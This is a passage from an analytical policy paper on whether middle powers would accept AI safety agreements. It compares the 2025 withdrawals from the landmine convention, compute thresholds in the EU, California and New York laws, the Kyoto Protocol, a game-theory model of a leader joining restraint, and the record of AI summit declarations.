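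*Changing History?*, by the political scientist Jennifer Erickson, explains how the smaller states kept control of the text. Canada worked with a core group of eight small states, the campaigners and the Red Cross. They negotiated outside the UN and did not require consensus. The United States wanted exceptions for its security needs, including in Korea, but the organisers refused because they did not want to weaken the ban. American and Russian diplomats attended only as observers, and China stayed away.

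Erickson also points out that the major powers did not try very hard to stop the ban, because it was popular and mines had little strategic value for them. They would have much more reason to obstruct a proposed AI treaty led by middle powers.

In December 1997, 122 states signed the landmine convention, which entered into force on 1 March 1999. Parties must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. In Erickson's assessment, many governments that never joined also largely complied, so the treaty had some influence on them even without the major powers, while they had little need for mines. That influence was limited, as Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' yearly survey, found that Russia and Myanmar, both outside the treaty, were using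 mines extensively.

The convention has no inspection body. Each party reports every year on its own stockpiles, minefields and clearance work. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation through the UN secretary-general, and the parties can vote to send a fact-finding mission. They sent none in the convention's first 25 years.

The convention gained 166 parties despite these weak checks, and they were not why five left. None of the five accused another party of cheating. Thailand did accuse Cambodia in July 2025 of laying new mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denied it, and both countries remain parties. If confidence in other members' compliance were decisive, Thailand would have been more likely to leave than Finland.

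### Five withdrawals in eight weeks

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) cited the increased threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus. Soon afterwards, Finland separately decided to leave.

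| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left | Main reason in its notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Greater flexibility in defending against Russia |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No adequate substitute for mines |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would slow an invasion and help to deter one |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Preparation for long and large-scale warfare |
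| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Disadvantage against enemies that can use mines |

Lithuania gave the clearest account of the treaty's limits, observing in its notice (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025) that Ukraine's membership had not stopped Russia, a non-party, from using mines on Ukrainian territory. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsakhkna, similarly rejected "unilateral restrictions on armaments that the adversary does not observe" (RBC-Ukraine, *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025).

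Latvia stressed in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that it had fulfilled its obligations for twenty years and had destroyed its whole stockpile by 2010. None of the five governments said the treaty treated its members unfairly. Finland's short explanation, the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), did not name Russia, although Finland has the longest border with Russia of the five.

Military need was probably not the only reason. On the day of the joint recommendation, Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the Estonian military saw no need for these mines and had no plans to stockpile them. He wanted the region to decide together, according to Euronews (2025). By June, the government cited the mines' possible military value as one of its reasons in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025). Solidarity with its neighbours and a wish to look determined may have mattered as much to Estonia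 as the mines' military value.

The convention's exit rule also encouraged them to leave quickly. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but if the state is then at war, it remains bound until the war ends. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a paper from an Estonian defence institute, argues that the five left while they could still do so lawfully. The negotiators had wanted to keep armies from dropping the ban when they most wanted to use mines, but the rule gave threatened governments a reason to leave before any fighting started. The test ban's exit clause has no wartime restriction. It will let a party leave with six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests" (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026).

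Ukraine's experience showed other states that they might be unable to leave if they waited until a war began. Ukraine could not withdraw during its war, so it announced a suspension from 17 July 2025, relying on the general law of treaties. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the current circumstances when Ukraine joined. Delval and Rogers find this difficult to defend, because the convention exists to restrain the use of mines in war. A fundamental change of circumstances can justify suspending a treaty only under very narrow conditions, and the convention was drafted with war in mind.

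UN officials and many delegations criticised the withdrawals, as Abramson reports, but none of the five states reversed its decision. Lithuania's defence ministry planned to open talks on buying or producing mines once the country's exit took effect, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Ukrinform reported that by late October 2026 Estonia's parliament had lifted a ban on transporting mines across the country. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warned of the danger to civilians. In November, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Finland and Poland planned to manufacture millions of mines.

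The Baltic governments say they would lay mines only if fighting broke out. Their plan for a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along the borders with Russia and Belarus includes mines, but Delval and Rogers describe only bunkers and anti-tank barriers there so far.

### A rival outside the treaty

Poland said in its notice (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025) that membership put it at a "grave disadvantage" and that enemies could exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". That asymmetry was between Poland and Russia, which had no duties under the convention. The convention gave Poland exactly the same duties as other members such as Canada and Germany.

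Inequality among a treaty's parties and exposure to a rival outside it need different remedies. Negotiators can reduce inequality by changing the terms, compensating the states that bear more, or giving those states a larger say. None of this would have made Poland safer from Russian troops. Better verification would not have helped either, because even if the convention had inspectors, they could not have entered Russia, which is not a party.

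The joining condition Bq + T − C − G > R shows the difference. B is the benefit from the other parties' restraint, and Russia adds nothing to it because Russia is not a party. Suppose Estonia values that benefit at 1, is certain that the other parties will comply (q = 1), receives no inducements (T = 0), has no grievance (G = 0) and gains nothing by staying out (R = 0). If giving up mines costs Estonia 0.5 (C = 0.5), it stays in the treaty. If the threat of invasion raises that cost to 3, it leaves, although it still trusts the other parties and has no complaint about the terms.

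Russia was already outside the convention when all five joined, so its absence alone cannot explain why they left. They joined when an invasion seemed unlikely and left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland and Poland were the last EU members to join, which suggests that their location made them hesitant from the start.

Norway and Japan have stayed in the treaty, although Norway also borders Russia and Japan faces Russia, China and North Korea, none of which is a party. Mines are probably less useful to them than to Poland, because Norway's border with Russia is short and remote and Japan is an island. South Korea, which has a heavily mined border with North Korea, never joined. The usefulness of mines seems to matter as much as having a hostile neighbour.

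This may also explain why *External threats and state support for arms control* (Risse 2024) found that rivalries and disputes had no significant effect on that support. A rival's restraint can offset what a threatened state gives up, but only if the rival belongs to the agreement. Studies that group agreements the rival has joined with those it hasn't could easily miss the effect.

The landmine withdrawals therefore strongly support a view based on security and only weakly support the fairness view. They support the assurance view only if it includes confidence in states that have promised nothing. In Kaplow's version, assurance is about whether members will keep their commitments, and the five had no reason to leave on that ground. A broader version, in which states consider whether their rivals are restrained by any means, fits the withdrawals much better but is hard to distinguish from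 ordinary security interest.

India's case is more complicated because it had both problems at once. In 1968 China was outside the NPT, so India faced unequal terms within the treaty and a nuclear-armed rival outside it. A rival's membership is reassuring only if the rules limit what the rival can do. The treaty let China keep its weapons, so India still refused to join after China did in 1992.

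## Which states AI compute thresholds bind, now and later

Current compute thresholds put middle powers in almost the opposite position to India's under the NPT, because most of the duties fall on the leading developers. The European Union, California and New York each adopted a threshold for their own market or territory, and no foreign government had to sign anything. These laws therefore cannot show whether middle powers would join an AI agreement, but they are the best available guide to whom a threshold in such an agreement would bind.

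### The three laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the rule as amended in July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable or influential enough. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the risk is absent.

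All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, further requires them to test these models with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

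The Commission's AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. The European Commission explains that the office can demand information or access to a model, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the law covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU as downloads or through cloud services. An American or Chinese developer can therefore avoid it only by staying out of the European market.

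California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about a new frontier model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

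New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to the same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and makes the large developers pay for the office that supervises them.

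| Law | Threshold | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Without undue delay | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 500 million dollars a year | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
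| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 500 million dollars a year | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2027 |

The two American laws are less secure than the European one. A December 2025 presidential order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The three laws require developers to test, plan and report, but none of them stops anyone from training a model of any size. These requirements are much closer to the declarations in the Chemical Weapons Convention than to the NPT's ban on acquiring weapons.

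### Whose models are above the lines

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU's threshold in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. The following totals group them by the developer's home country.

| Country | Developers | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Of these, models with estimates above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 26 | 2 |
| China | 3 | 4 | 0 |
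| France | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Developers don't always train their models where they are based, and a developer can work in more than one country, as Google's AI division does in London and California. Legal duties usually depend more on the company than on the location of its computers.

The two models above 10²⁶ are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The Claude estimate is speculative, and Epoch thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. Epoch gives no estimate for eight other models, all American, so some of them may also be above 10²⁶.

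The middle powers' three entries are just as uncertain. Two belong to the French company Mistral and one to Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Epoch marks all three estimates as low-precision, and the largest is only about twice the European threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch believes another 22 models are below the threshold but cannot rule out that they are above it. The number of middle-power models above the threshold at that time could have been zero, or somewhat more than three.

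The list ends in mid-2025, so today's totals are higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast with 90 per cent confidence that 103 to 306 models would be above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. It also found that the number above any fixed threshold grows faster each year. A threshold that covered two models in 2025 could cover dozens soon afterwards, and some of those will probably come from countries that have none above it now.

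The United States and China's share of computation has not fallen, however. The writer Dror Poleg charted Epoch's data up to August 2026 and found that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models. The number of middle-power models above the threshold can grow without changing that share much, because one model at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much computation as fifty at 10²⁵.

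### Fixed and moving thresholds

Consider a developer in a middle power whose largest training run used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the European threshold. If its runs grow fourfold each year, it passes 10²⁵ after six months. The time it takes to reach any fixed threshold T from a starting point F, growing by a factor g each year, is

years = log(T ÷ F) ÷ log g.

For the American threshold of 10²⁶, T ÷ F is 20 and g is 4, so the answer is about 2.2 years. Fourfold growth is slightly slower than the 4.4-fold yearly growth in training computation that Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, attributes to Epoch. A company with less money might only double its training computation each year, and would then need 4.3 years.

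If a government signed an agreement today with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶, this developer would therefore have duties under it from early 2029. Ministers might overlook this, since the agreement would bind nobody in their country at first. They might also notice, and object to a burden that their officials had told them would fall on others.

If the threshold moves with the frontier, the developer never reaches it as long as both grow at the same rate. Suppose the threshold also starts at 10²⁶ and rises fourfold each year to match the leading models. After 2.2 years the developer has reached 10²⁶, but the threshold is at 2 × 10²⁷, still twenty times higher. If the developer's training runs grew fivefold each year instead, catching up would take more than thirteen years.

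Existing laws set fixed thresholds that officials must review. One stated aim of SB 53 is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they still apply to the frontier. If the legislature follows advice to update them, California's threshold will move with the frontier.

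The AI Act also requires the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but these could justify opposite changes. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies reach the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant for the few most advanced models.

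A fixed compute threshold delays a middle power's obligations, while one that rises over time may let it avoid them indefinitely. A rising threshold seems better for the middle power's companies, but it gives the leaders reason to object, because they would have to meet the requirements at every stage while a follower could later build an equally large model without meeting any of them.

### How the thresholds lose their grip

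Both kinds of threshold rest on the assumption that training computation is a reasonable measure of danger. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that better algorithms could eventually make training runs below a threshold dangerous too. If a dangerous capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement halves each year, it will take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, well below California's threshold. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP and rose fourfold a year would by then be 64 times the requirement.

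Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computation each time it answers a question. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, depend heavily on this, which is why Epoch could not estimate the training computation of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores. SB 53 counts the computation used for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, towards its total, but not the computation used to answer questions. A model below the threshold may therefore be as capable as one above it if it uses more computation to answer.

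Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, create a different gap. A company in Seoul could cheaply adapt a large American or Chinese model. California's definition covers developers that have themselves used the required amount of computation, so it probably would not cover this company. The European Commission likewise does not treat every modification as a new model. The original developer may have run every test the law requires, but someone else can then remove the safeguards.

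A follower can also use distillation, training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. It may then approach the stronger model's abilities while staying well below the compute threshold.

These weaknesses appear to favour middle powers, whose companies could obtain capable models without legal duties, but they also make the exemption less likely to last. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. If the parties to an AI agreement reached the same conclusion, they would have to lower the threshold, and many of the newly covered developers would be in countries that had joined on the understanding that the rules would not apply to them. This would resemble asking non-nuclear states to accept the Additional Protocol decades after they had joined the NPT.

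### Do rules for the leaders cost everyone else nothing?

Compute thresholds place almost no burden on a state with no large AI developer and little use for foreign models. This is harder to say of a country that has a promising AI company or relies on foreign models, and most middle powers fit at least one of these descriptions.

The most obvious problem is companies near the threshold. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, and Mistral later became one of the few companies outside the United States and China with models estimated to be above the threshold. The same duty is a heavier burden for a small company. If testing and reporting cost 5 million dollars a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of 10 billion dollars, but 5 per cent for one with sales of 100 million. The smaller company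 might stop just below the threshold, or train a smaller model than its customers want.

The revenue test in the American laws, which legislators designed to spare start-ups, would protect that small company from the heaviest duties. It would give less protection to newcomers that belong to large groups, because the laws add up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Aramco's sales run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so its AI division would count as large with its first model above 10²⁶ operations, even if it had little experience. Several South Korean developers also belong to big industrial groups.

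Rules that bind only foreign developers can also disadvantage the countries that use their models. A developer that must run more tests may release its models later or charge more for them. If a model fails the tests, the developer may withhold it from the public, including foreign customers, but keep using it internally and perhaps let its government use it.

Foreigners' access to American AI models can change quickly. In June 2026, an American order cut them off from Anthropic's models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that this came less than two weeks after Anthropic had announced wider access to Mythos for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The administration also appeared to press OpenAI into limiting access to its newest model, before lifting both restrictions. These were export and security measures that no compute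 threshold triggered, but an American safety rule could have the same effect on foreigners without being aimed at them.

The harm from such a loss depends on the "frontier premium", Winter-Levy and colleagues' term for the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. A hospital in Brazil can switch to an open model with little disruption if the gap is small. A large and growing gap gives the US government the motive and the means to decide who gets the best systems. A middle power would then have good reason to ask for guaranteed access before endorsing any rule that let the leaders withhold their models.

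Regulators in middle powers would face a similar problem when enforcing their own rules. The AI Office can have a dangerous American model withdrawn from the European market, but European companies would then lose access to it.

### A cap on training

A cap that forbade everyone to train above a certain amount of compute would be much more restrictive than present laws, but it could narrow the gap between followers and the leader. Suppose the leader's largest model used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower's used 5 × 10²⁴, a hundredth as much. If both grow fourfold each year, the leader stays a hundred times ahead. With a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower can keep growing for 2.2 years before it reaches the cap. The leader may keep its existing model but may not train a larger one, so over that time its compute advantage shrinks from a hundredfold to fivefold.

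The cap brings the follower closer to the leaders but makes the remaining gap permanent. France or South Korea might welcome this if they doubted they could ever keep pace, but a country that expected to overtake the leaders would see the cap as permanently preventing it from doing so.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken control of dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and others, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals should not be expected to find such proposals fair. However, the Soviet Union was a great power with its own bomb project, so its refusal is better evidence of how China would react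 to an American lead than of how Canada would.

The power to grant exceptions could matter as much as the cap itself. Aarne and Petrie describe how governments might respond to a major AI accident by banning all computing jobs above a moderate size, then permitting particular kinds as they proved safe. A middle power could accept the initial ban and still object if the United States and China alone decided which jobs to permit.

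### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is probably the best-known treaty that put its main duties on the leading countries. It limited greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries but not for developing ones, on the grounds that rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to deal with it. Nearly all the exempt countries joined. They gave up little and could earn money through the Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones.

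The United States, then the largest emitter, signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Five months before negotiators finished the text, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. When President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, he complained that it exempted China and India and would harm the American economy. The state with the heaviest burden complained most loudly about unfairness, and the countries that benefited from the unequal terms had no reason to object.

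The American refusal also gave other countries more bargaining power. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by industrialised countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36 per cent and Russia 17, so once the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and many observers believed it did so in exchange for that agreement.

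Canada, a middle power with an emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Its emissions were far above the target, and its environment minister argued that a protocol covering neither the United States nor China could not work. Canada's position resembled that of a country with a company just above a compute threshold, because it had some of the leaders' obligations while competing with an American economy that had none.

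A compute threshold would avoid one of the Kyoto Protocol's faults. Kyoto limited only the industrialised countries listed in a 1992 convention, so China still had no limit when it became the largest emitter in about 2006. A threshold stated in FLOP would cover Chinese developers as soon as they crossed it. American senators could not object that the rule exempted their main rival, although they could still object that China would cheat. The burden would also be narrower, because emission limits affect a whole economy, whereas only a dozen developers had models on Epoch's list.

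### When a leader would join

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine when a leader would accept restraint. They have in mind agreements that rely on tamper-resistant hardware in AI chips to show how their owners use them. Two major powers, or blocs, either restrain AI development together or race. Cooperation is worth 1 to each of them. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is a power's chance of winning if it does not, that power does better by cooperating when

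W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 for W and 0.1 for d as reasonable values. They base d on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raised this to 0.1 because respondents had already allowed for the possibility that governments would coordinate. With these values, a power cooperates if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent.

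The model was built mainly for states already inside an agreement, where p, a state's chance of winning the race, depends on how quickly others would detect cheating. If they would detect it almost at once, p is close to a half and neither side gains by cheating. Before an agreement exists, p depends on who is ahead. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from cooperating, so it stays out.

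Aarne and Petrie suggest that even such a leader might join, given plausible values, but it would do so only if it valued victory at less than about 1.39 or put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. Once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/W, or one-third in this example, no lead is large enough to make racing worthwhile. (Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/W, which does not follow from their condition.) A government's beliefs about the danger can therefore matter more than the size of its lead. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and his colleagues find something similar in nuclear history, where the superpowers agreed on the NPT only after each had become vulnerable to the other.

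The model probably makes agreement look somewhat too easy, because it treats losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would consider a catastrophe worse. If losing were worth 0.3, the leader in the example would have an expected payoff from racing of about 1.13 instead of 1.08.

The model leaves out middle powers, but some of them could change its result. If the Netherlands and South Korea could credibly threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips from a state that refused to join the agreement, the leader's chance of winning might fall from 80 to 70 per cent. Racing would then be worth 0.95, and the leader would do better to join.

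The state that is behind could instead offer concessions, such as a larger share of the permitted computing, that make cooperation worth more than 1.08 to the leader. The leader would then have a reason to join, but the agreement would be less equal than the one it refused.

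## How middle powers have responded to AI safety rules so far

No binding global treaty on AI safety exists, so no middle power has had the chance to refuse one. The closest evidence comes from four summit declarations, a human rights convention, two United Nations bodies and two groups led by the United States and China. No middle power is known to have stayed out of any of them because it thought the obligations were unequal. France, Germany and Italy raised the strongest objection to obligations in 2023, when they tried to keep binding rules for foundation models (large models that companies adapt to many uses) out of a European law. All three eventually accepted such rules.

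### What a voluntary declaration can reveal

Signing a declaration places almost no burden on a government, so C is close to zero in the joining condition Bq + T − C − G > R. Even a state that expects little from the other signatories may as well join. Its signature doesn't show that it would let inspectors into its data centres or limit what its companies train. A refusal over unequal terms would be more informative, because a government would have to care a great deal about those terms to reject an agreement that places so little burden on it.

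Some objections never become public because diplomats usually settle most of a summit text before ministers arrive. A government that disliked a sentence could get it deleted and then sign, so the published texts show only the unequal provisions that survived.

Middle powers have endorsed at least one AI safety statement that sets unequal duties. At the first AI summit, in Britain in November 2023, governments agreed that developers of frontier systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Most of those developers were American, so the duty was unequal, though vague. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria endorsed the declaration, as did the United States and China. Leaders at the next summit, in Seoul, recognised a similar "particular responsibility", according to the UK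 government. Countries without frontier developers had little reason to object to either statement of responsibility, since neither gave them any duties.

### Who joined and who stayed out

| Text or body | Date | Legal force | Joined | Absent or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Voluntary | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and Brazil | No refusal recorded |
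| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Voluntary | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States, India, France and Japan | China, Brazil |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Voluntary | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China, India and Brazil | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Voluntary | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom | No leading AI country |
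| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened September 2024 | Binding on states that ratify | Early signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada and Japan | China, India, Brazil and South Korea were not among them |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | August 2025 | Advisory | UN members created both by consensus; 117 later approved the panel's experts | United States and Paraguay voted against the experts |
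| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Political declaration | 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea, India and the EU | China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Membership organisation | 29 founding members, convened by China | United States |

The Seoul statement was the most demanding of the four summit texts. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a plan to agree on when a model's capabilities pose severe risks, such as by helping someone make biological weapons or evading human oversight. Governments were to discuss proposals at the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. Six were from middle powers: Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and two developers in the United Arab Emirates. The six accepted the same voluntary duties as OpenAI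 and Google.

China took part in the Seoul talks, but neither it nor Brazil signed the ministerial statement. Brazil does not seem to have given unequal duties as a reason for not signing, and it did sign at Bletchley before Seoul and in Paris and New Delhi afterwards. If any middle power had a hidden grievance about frontier rules, Brazil's missing signature at Seoul would be the most likely sign of it.

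The Paris statement did not include the shared risk thresholds. The text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of signatories, deals mostly with access, jobs, energy and market concentration. On safety, it only notes the earlier voluntary commitments. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every EU delegation voted to endorse the statement.

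The New Delhi Declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). It had 88 signatories when the summit closed. Within three days, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had also joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The texts gained signatories as they became less demanding, which the supposed trade-off between depth and breadth would predict. But the increase may also reflect wider participation, since Britain invited only a small group to Bletchley, while more than 100 countries took part in the summits in Paris and New Delhi. None of the texts included inspections, so they are not a test of Kaplow's argument that verification attracts members.

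The Council of Europe convention is the only legally binding text in the table, but it is a poor test of whether unequal obligations keep countries out. It gives its parties the same duties whatever the size of their AI companies, it focuses on protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it exempts national security. A government may also stay out simply because it sees the convention as a European project.

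In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of scientists on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. The main objector was the United States, a leading AI power. When the Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, the United States called the panel an overreach, while its European and Asian allies voted in favour.

### The two refusals in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom are the only countries known to have openly declined to endorse an AI summit text. Four others that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) are also missing from the Paris statement's list of signatories, but their governments may simply not have decided in time.

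The American and British refusals were "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech. He also told other countries that relying on cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. Britain wanted the text to do more. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the challenge AI poses to national security.

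Some observers doubted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025) and denied following Washington. But the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was to visit President Trump later that month and hoped to avoid American tariffs.

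Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement looks incomplete given what it did a year later. ThePrint (2026) lists both the United Kingdom and the United States among the signatories of the New Delhi declaration, which was hardly clearer about global governance or tougher on security than the Paris statement. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which suggests that the alliance mattered at least as much as the wording. Britain did not complain in either year that its duties were heavier than anyone else's.

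### The European dispute of 2023

France, Germany and Italy objected to obligations for the developers of foundation models in the EU's draft AI Act. The European Parliament had voted to add these duties in June 2023, and by the autumn negotiators were discussing a tiered system with stricter rules for the most powerful models. The three governments opposed any binding rules for foundation models at a meeting on 10 November, which then broke down. They then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under their proposal, developers would publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first, and the law would regulate how people used AI rather than the models themselves.

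France and Germany both had companies to protect. Mistral was a few months old and already the French government's main hope for a national AI developer. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, campaigned against the rules. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which announced that month that it had raised about 500 million dollars. Italy had no comparable developer, so protecting a national company explains its position less well.

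None of these companies was close to the threshold the law eventually set. Mistral's only public model had 7 billion parameters, so reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken about 240 trillion tokens of training text, far more than any developer was using. The governments were therefore objecting to duties their companies expected to face later. A middle power with a growing AI industry might react the same way to a fixed threshold in a treaty.

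The three governments also argued against an exemption that would have favoured their own companies. Parliament had suggested that a code of conduct at first bind only the largest providers, most of them American. France, Germany and Italy replied that customers might trust the exempt European firms less, and proposed that the same rules apply to small and large providers. An exemption can hurt the companies that receive it if buyers treat compliance as a mark of quality. But the three governments wanted the common rules to be light, so equal treatment would have placed little burden on their companies.

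EU negotiators agreed in December 2023 on binding duties for all providers and heavier ones for those above the threshold. A few days later, French President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out longest, but on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

That outcome does not show that France, Germany and Italy would have joined a treaty on the same terms. The Council of the EU can pass such a law by majority, and blocking one takes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three had nearly half the population but needed a fourth state. A government that expects to lose the vote has good reason to bargain for changes and then agree, whereas nobody can outvote a government that declines to sign a treaty. The three also wanted to keep the single market,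 so leaving the EU over one law was never a serious option.

### What governments ask for

Governments' complaints about AI fall into four groups: obligations, access to models and chips, influence over the rules, and dependence on foreign suppliers. Among India, Brazil, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom, only France has clearly objected to obligations, arguing that they would burden its own developers. Few of the other countries' public statements concern obligations.

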